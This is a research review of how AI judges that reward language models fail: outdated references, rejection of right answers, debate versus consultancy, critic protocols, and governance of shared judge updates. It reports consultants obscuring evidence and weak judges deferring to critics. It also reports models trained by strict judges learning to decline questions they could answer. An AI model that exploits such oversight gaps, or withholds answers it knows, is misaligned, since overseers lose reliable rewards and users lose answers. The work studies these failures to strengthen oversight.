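### Why an average error rate can mislead

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a condition for learning from an unreliable judge:

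$$J = P(\text{accept}\mid\text{right answer}) - P(\text{accept}\mid\text{wrong answer})$$

In their model, training moves towards right answers if $J$ is above zero, with the judge's errors only slowing it down, and towards wrong answers if $J$ is below zero. They saw the same switch near $J = 0$ when they corrupted the rewards of a model learning to write Python.

In the example with 20 expired answers, the judge accepts 80% of right answers. If wrong answers are spread evenly over the questions and always match the old fact on expired questions, the judge accepts 20% of them. Overall, $J = 0.6$, which looks safe, but $J = -1$ on the expired questions because the judge rejects every current answer and accepts every old one. Applying the formula to expired answers is an inference, but it shows why a developer should measure a judge's errors separately for questions whose answers change.

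### When a judge doubts a whole category

Doubts about a kind of question can spread to other questions, while errors on a single question may not. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A model got 1 point if the judge accepted its answer, 0 if the judge rejected it, and half a point for declining.

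A judge favored wrong answers from the model trained with it, but mostly on the training questions. On those questions, it rewarded the model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was 3 points.

Rejecting right answers had a wider effect. The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly. A strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 answers. After training, Llama was tested on questions it had not trained on. It declined to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, but still named present-day capitals. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had declined.

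To check the cause, they copied another judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers:

| Right answers rejected, out of 12 | Known former-state capitals Llama declined | Known former-state capitals Qwen declined |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

The loss did not show in the models' overall accuracy or in how often they declined. A majority vote of five judges didn't prevent it either, because the judges all had the same doubt.

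An older judge might similarly doubt right answers about recent appointments, and a newer model might then learn to decline questions it could have answered. This is an inference from small models and a different category of question, and it applies only if the model earns some reward for declining. Developers can check for this as Yue and Vance recommend, by counting how often the judge rejects right answers of each kind before training and how often the model declines questions of each kind afterwards.

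### Ways to weaken the effect

A judge that searches can discover that a reference answer is out of date, but this helps only if the developer lets it correct or report the reference. Filtering out questions whose answers change prevents outdated references from producing bad rewards, but also removes the chance to teach the model about recent changes. Giving each question an as-of date avoids both problems because the correct answer for that date doesn't change.

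Replacing the judge with the model's own majority answer is less suitable here, because if a fact changed after the model's cutoff, most of its attempts may agree on the old answer. In Yue and Vance's tests, rewarding agreement with the majority worked about as well as an answer key on average, without labels or a judge. Yang and colleagues similarly replace suspect labels with an answer that becomes steadily more common as training continues.

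### An older judge of a newer model

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges to choose between a right and a wrong answer from the same model. The older models solved 17% to 26% of the mathematics problems on a first attempt, and the newer ones solved 42% to 50%. Every judge trained on the older models' answers did worse on the newer models' answers.

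Part of that drop could come from stronger models making mistakes that are harder to spot. It is better to compare both kinds of judge on the same newer answers, and there the judges retrained on newer answers did better by up to 7.6 percentage points. The correct answers to the problems had not changed, so the study measures the effect of unfamiliarity with newer models' work, not of outdated facts. An older judge assessing claims about recent events could have both problems.

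A judge might be trained before the Exponential Time Hypothesis is refuted, then have to grade a newer model's report of a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT. The judge's doubt would be reasonable, since many claimed solutions to famous problems turn out to be wrong. But a reward of 0 would teach the newer model to stop reporting a true result. Leaving the question out of training until someone has checked the report would lose only one training example.

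With a machine-checked proof, the judge can check a newer model's claim without relying on its own memory or trusting the model. It can run the proof checker, make sure that the proof adds no unproved assumptions, and confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in English. A weaker judge may be able to do all this without understanding how the proof was found. A second checker can reduce the remaining risk of a software error.

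Most empirical claims can't be checked the way a proof can. Suppose a newer model reports that a drug doctors had dismissed reduced deaths in a trial. A program can recalculate the statistics, but it can't confirm from the report that the patients existed or that the researchers assigned them to treatments at random. The judge can ask for the registered plan, the raw data and an independent trial. Each should change its confidence, though none is as conclusive as a checked proof. Some changes in the world are easier to verify. For example, a dated official notice is usually enough to confirm an appointment.

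### Can argument correct an outdated judge?

In debate, two AI systems defend opposing answers and a judge chooses between them. In consultancy, one system argues for a single answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' errors came from consultants obscuring the relevant evidence.

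*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on judges who started with true or false beliefs about ten areas of science and technology. For example, someone who believes supersonic airliners never existed is more likely to accept a false claim about US policy on them. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters.

People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but did not improve after consultancy. These percentages fit a group of 92 people, in which 15 more were right after the debate than before. Random guessing would score 50%, so it could account for more than half of the gain, and 57.6% is not clearly above that level. The evidence is stronger when this group is combined with people who read a debate before a group discussion. After the debate, 61% of the combined group were right, as were 74% of those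 who were at least 75% confident.

For AI judges, Carro and colleagues supplied the false beliefs in the prompt. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Judge | False belief: before debate | After | No assigned belief: before debate | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1 | 8.1 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7 | 5.6 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5 | 20.2 | 91.8 | 91.3 |

Debate corrected some of Gemini's errors, but Gemini was still wrong about 80% of the time. The other two judges moved further towards the false belief. This may be partly because they were told both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough.

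A judge that is actually outdated could be harder to correct than Carro's AI judges. Those judges probably had the right facts in their training data, so a debater only had to bring them back to what they had learned, but an outdated judge has no such knowledge. Slocum and colleagues found that false beliefs from training on synthetic documents usually survived a debate, while false beliefs from a prompt often did not.

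Adding judges helped only in some cases. When Carro's panels were three copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often (25.8% of cases) than wrong ones (17.7%). Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from five models. But models from different developers can share a training cutoff, so a panel that has to detect recent changes also needs members with later cutoffs or access to search.

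### Giving the judge something to check

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied a simpler form of debate on programming and logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed an answer, a second copy of that model criticised or endorsed it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. Adding the critic raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three of five pairings and made no clear difference in the other two.

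The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising right answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one unsuccessful pairing, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic. With a critic, that fell to between 16% and 31%, as the judge began to summarise the critic's opinion instead. A single critique worked about as well as a longer exchange.

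Most of the benefit of adding a critic came from rejecting wrong answers, but an outdated judge's main problem is rejecting right ones. Claude Opus 4.5 is the closest match to an outdated judge because it was too reluctant to accept right answers at first, and it accepted more of them with a critic. All of these tasks had answers a program could verify, and Elasky and colleagues did not test the method on questions without such a check.

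The debaters can also work towards agreement. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), this approach did 6.3% better than debate with the weakest judges, but 3.7% and 2.8% worse with stronger ones. If both debaters have learned the same outdated fact, they may agree on it.

The experiments give little reason to expect that persuasive argument alone will update a judge's beliefs. A newer model should instead give the judge something it can verify, such as a dated official record or a test case where the old belief leads to the wrong answer.

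### Who may change a widely used judge's view?

If arguments can't reliably correct a judge, someone has to decide when to update it. When many developers use the same judge, that decision affects every model they train with it.

Central updating is fast and consistent. When someone new takes office, one correction can reach every user of the judge, and two companies won't train their models on opposite answers. Smaller developers also don't have to maintain their own records.

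But a single error in a shared record also reaches every judge that relies on it. Suppose nine judges each have an independent 5% chance of being wrong about a claim. A majority would be wrong about once in 30,000 claims. If all nine instead copy one source with the same error rate, they will all be wrong about once in 20 claims. Real judges are not fully independent to begin with, and a shared record makes them less so. Shah and colleagues found that judges given an incomplete record missed errors they could otherwise have caught.

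One party's interests can spread in the same way. A government may want its own account of a pandemic treated as settled, and a company may want a favourable verdict on its products. Letting every developer choose its own updates would limit their influence, but it would also let developers keep outdated verdicts that suit them.

How a judge's reference answers are updated should depend on the kind of claim. One organisation can update who holds each office, using dated official records. Standards bodies can supply their current definitions, as long as the judge keeps the old ones for older claims. No single government or company should be able to change the verdict on a contested claim. The judge's operator should publish the proposed change and the evidence for it, and people independent of whoever requested the change should decide whether to make it.

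The example record below uses real evidence but an invented request, in which a government agency asks an AI judge's operator to change the judge's verdict on whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requested change | From "not enough evidence" to "supported" |
| Evidence offered | ODNI's June 2026 press release and the documents published with it |
| Evidence against the change | One of those documents gives equal weight to natural emergence; most published science favours an animal origin |
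| Decision | Keep the verdict, and add that ODNI now describes a leak as the source |
| Reason | The agency's position changed, but the documents don't settle the origin |
| Next review | When China releases the early genetic sequences, or someone submits other new evidence |

Anyone should be able to appeal a decision by submitting evidence, and the people who made the decision should not hear the appeal. The operator also needs to record which version of the judge supplied each training reward. If an appeal succeeds, correcting the judge won't fix the models already trained on its rewards, so their developers will need that record to find which ones to test and retrain.
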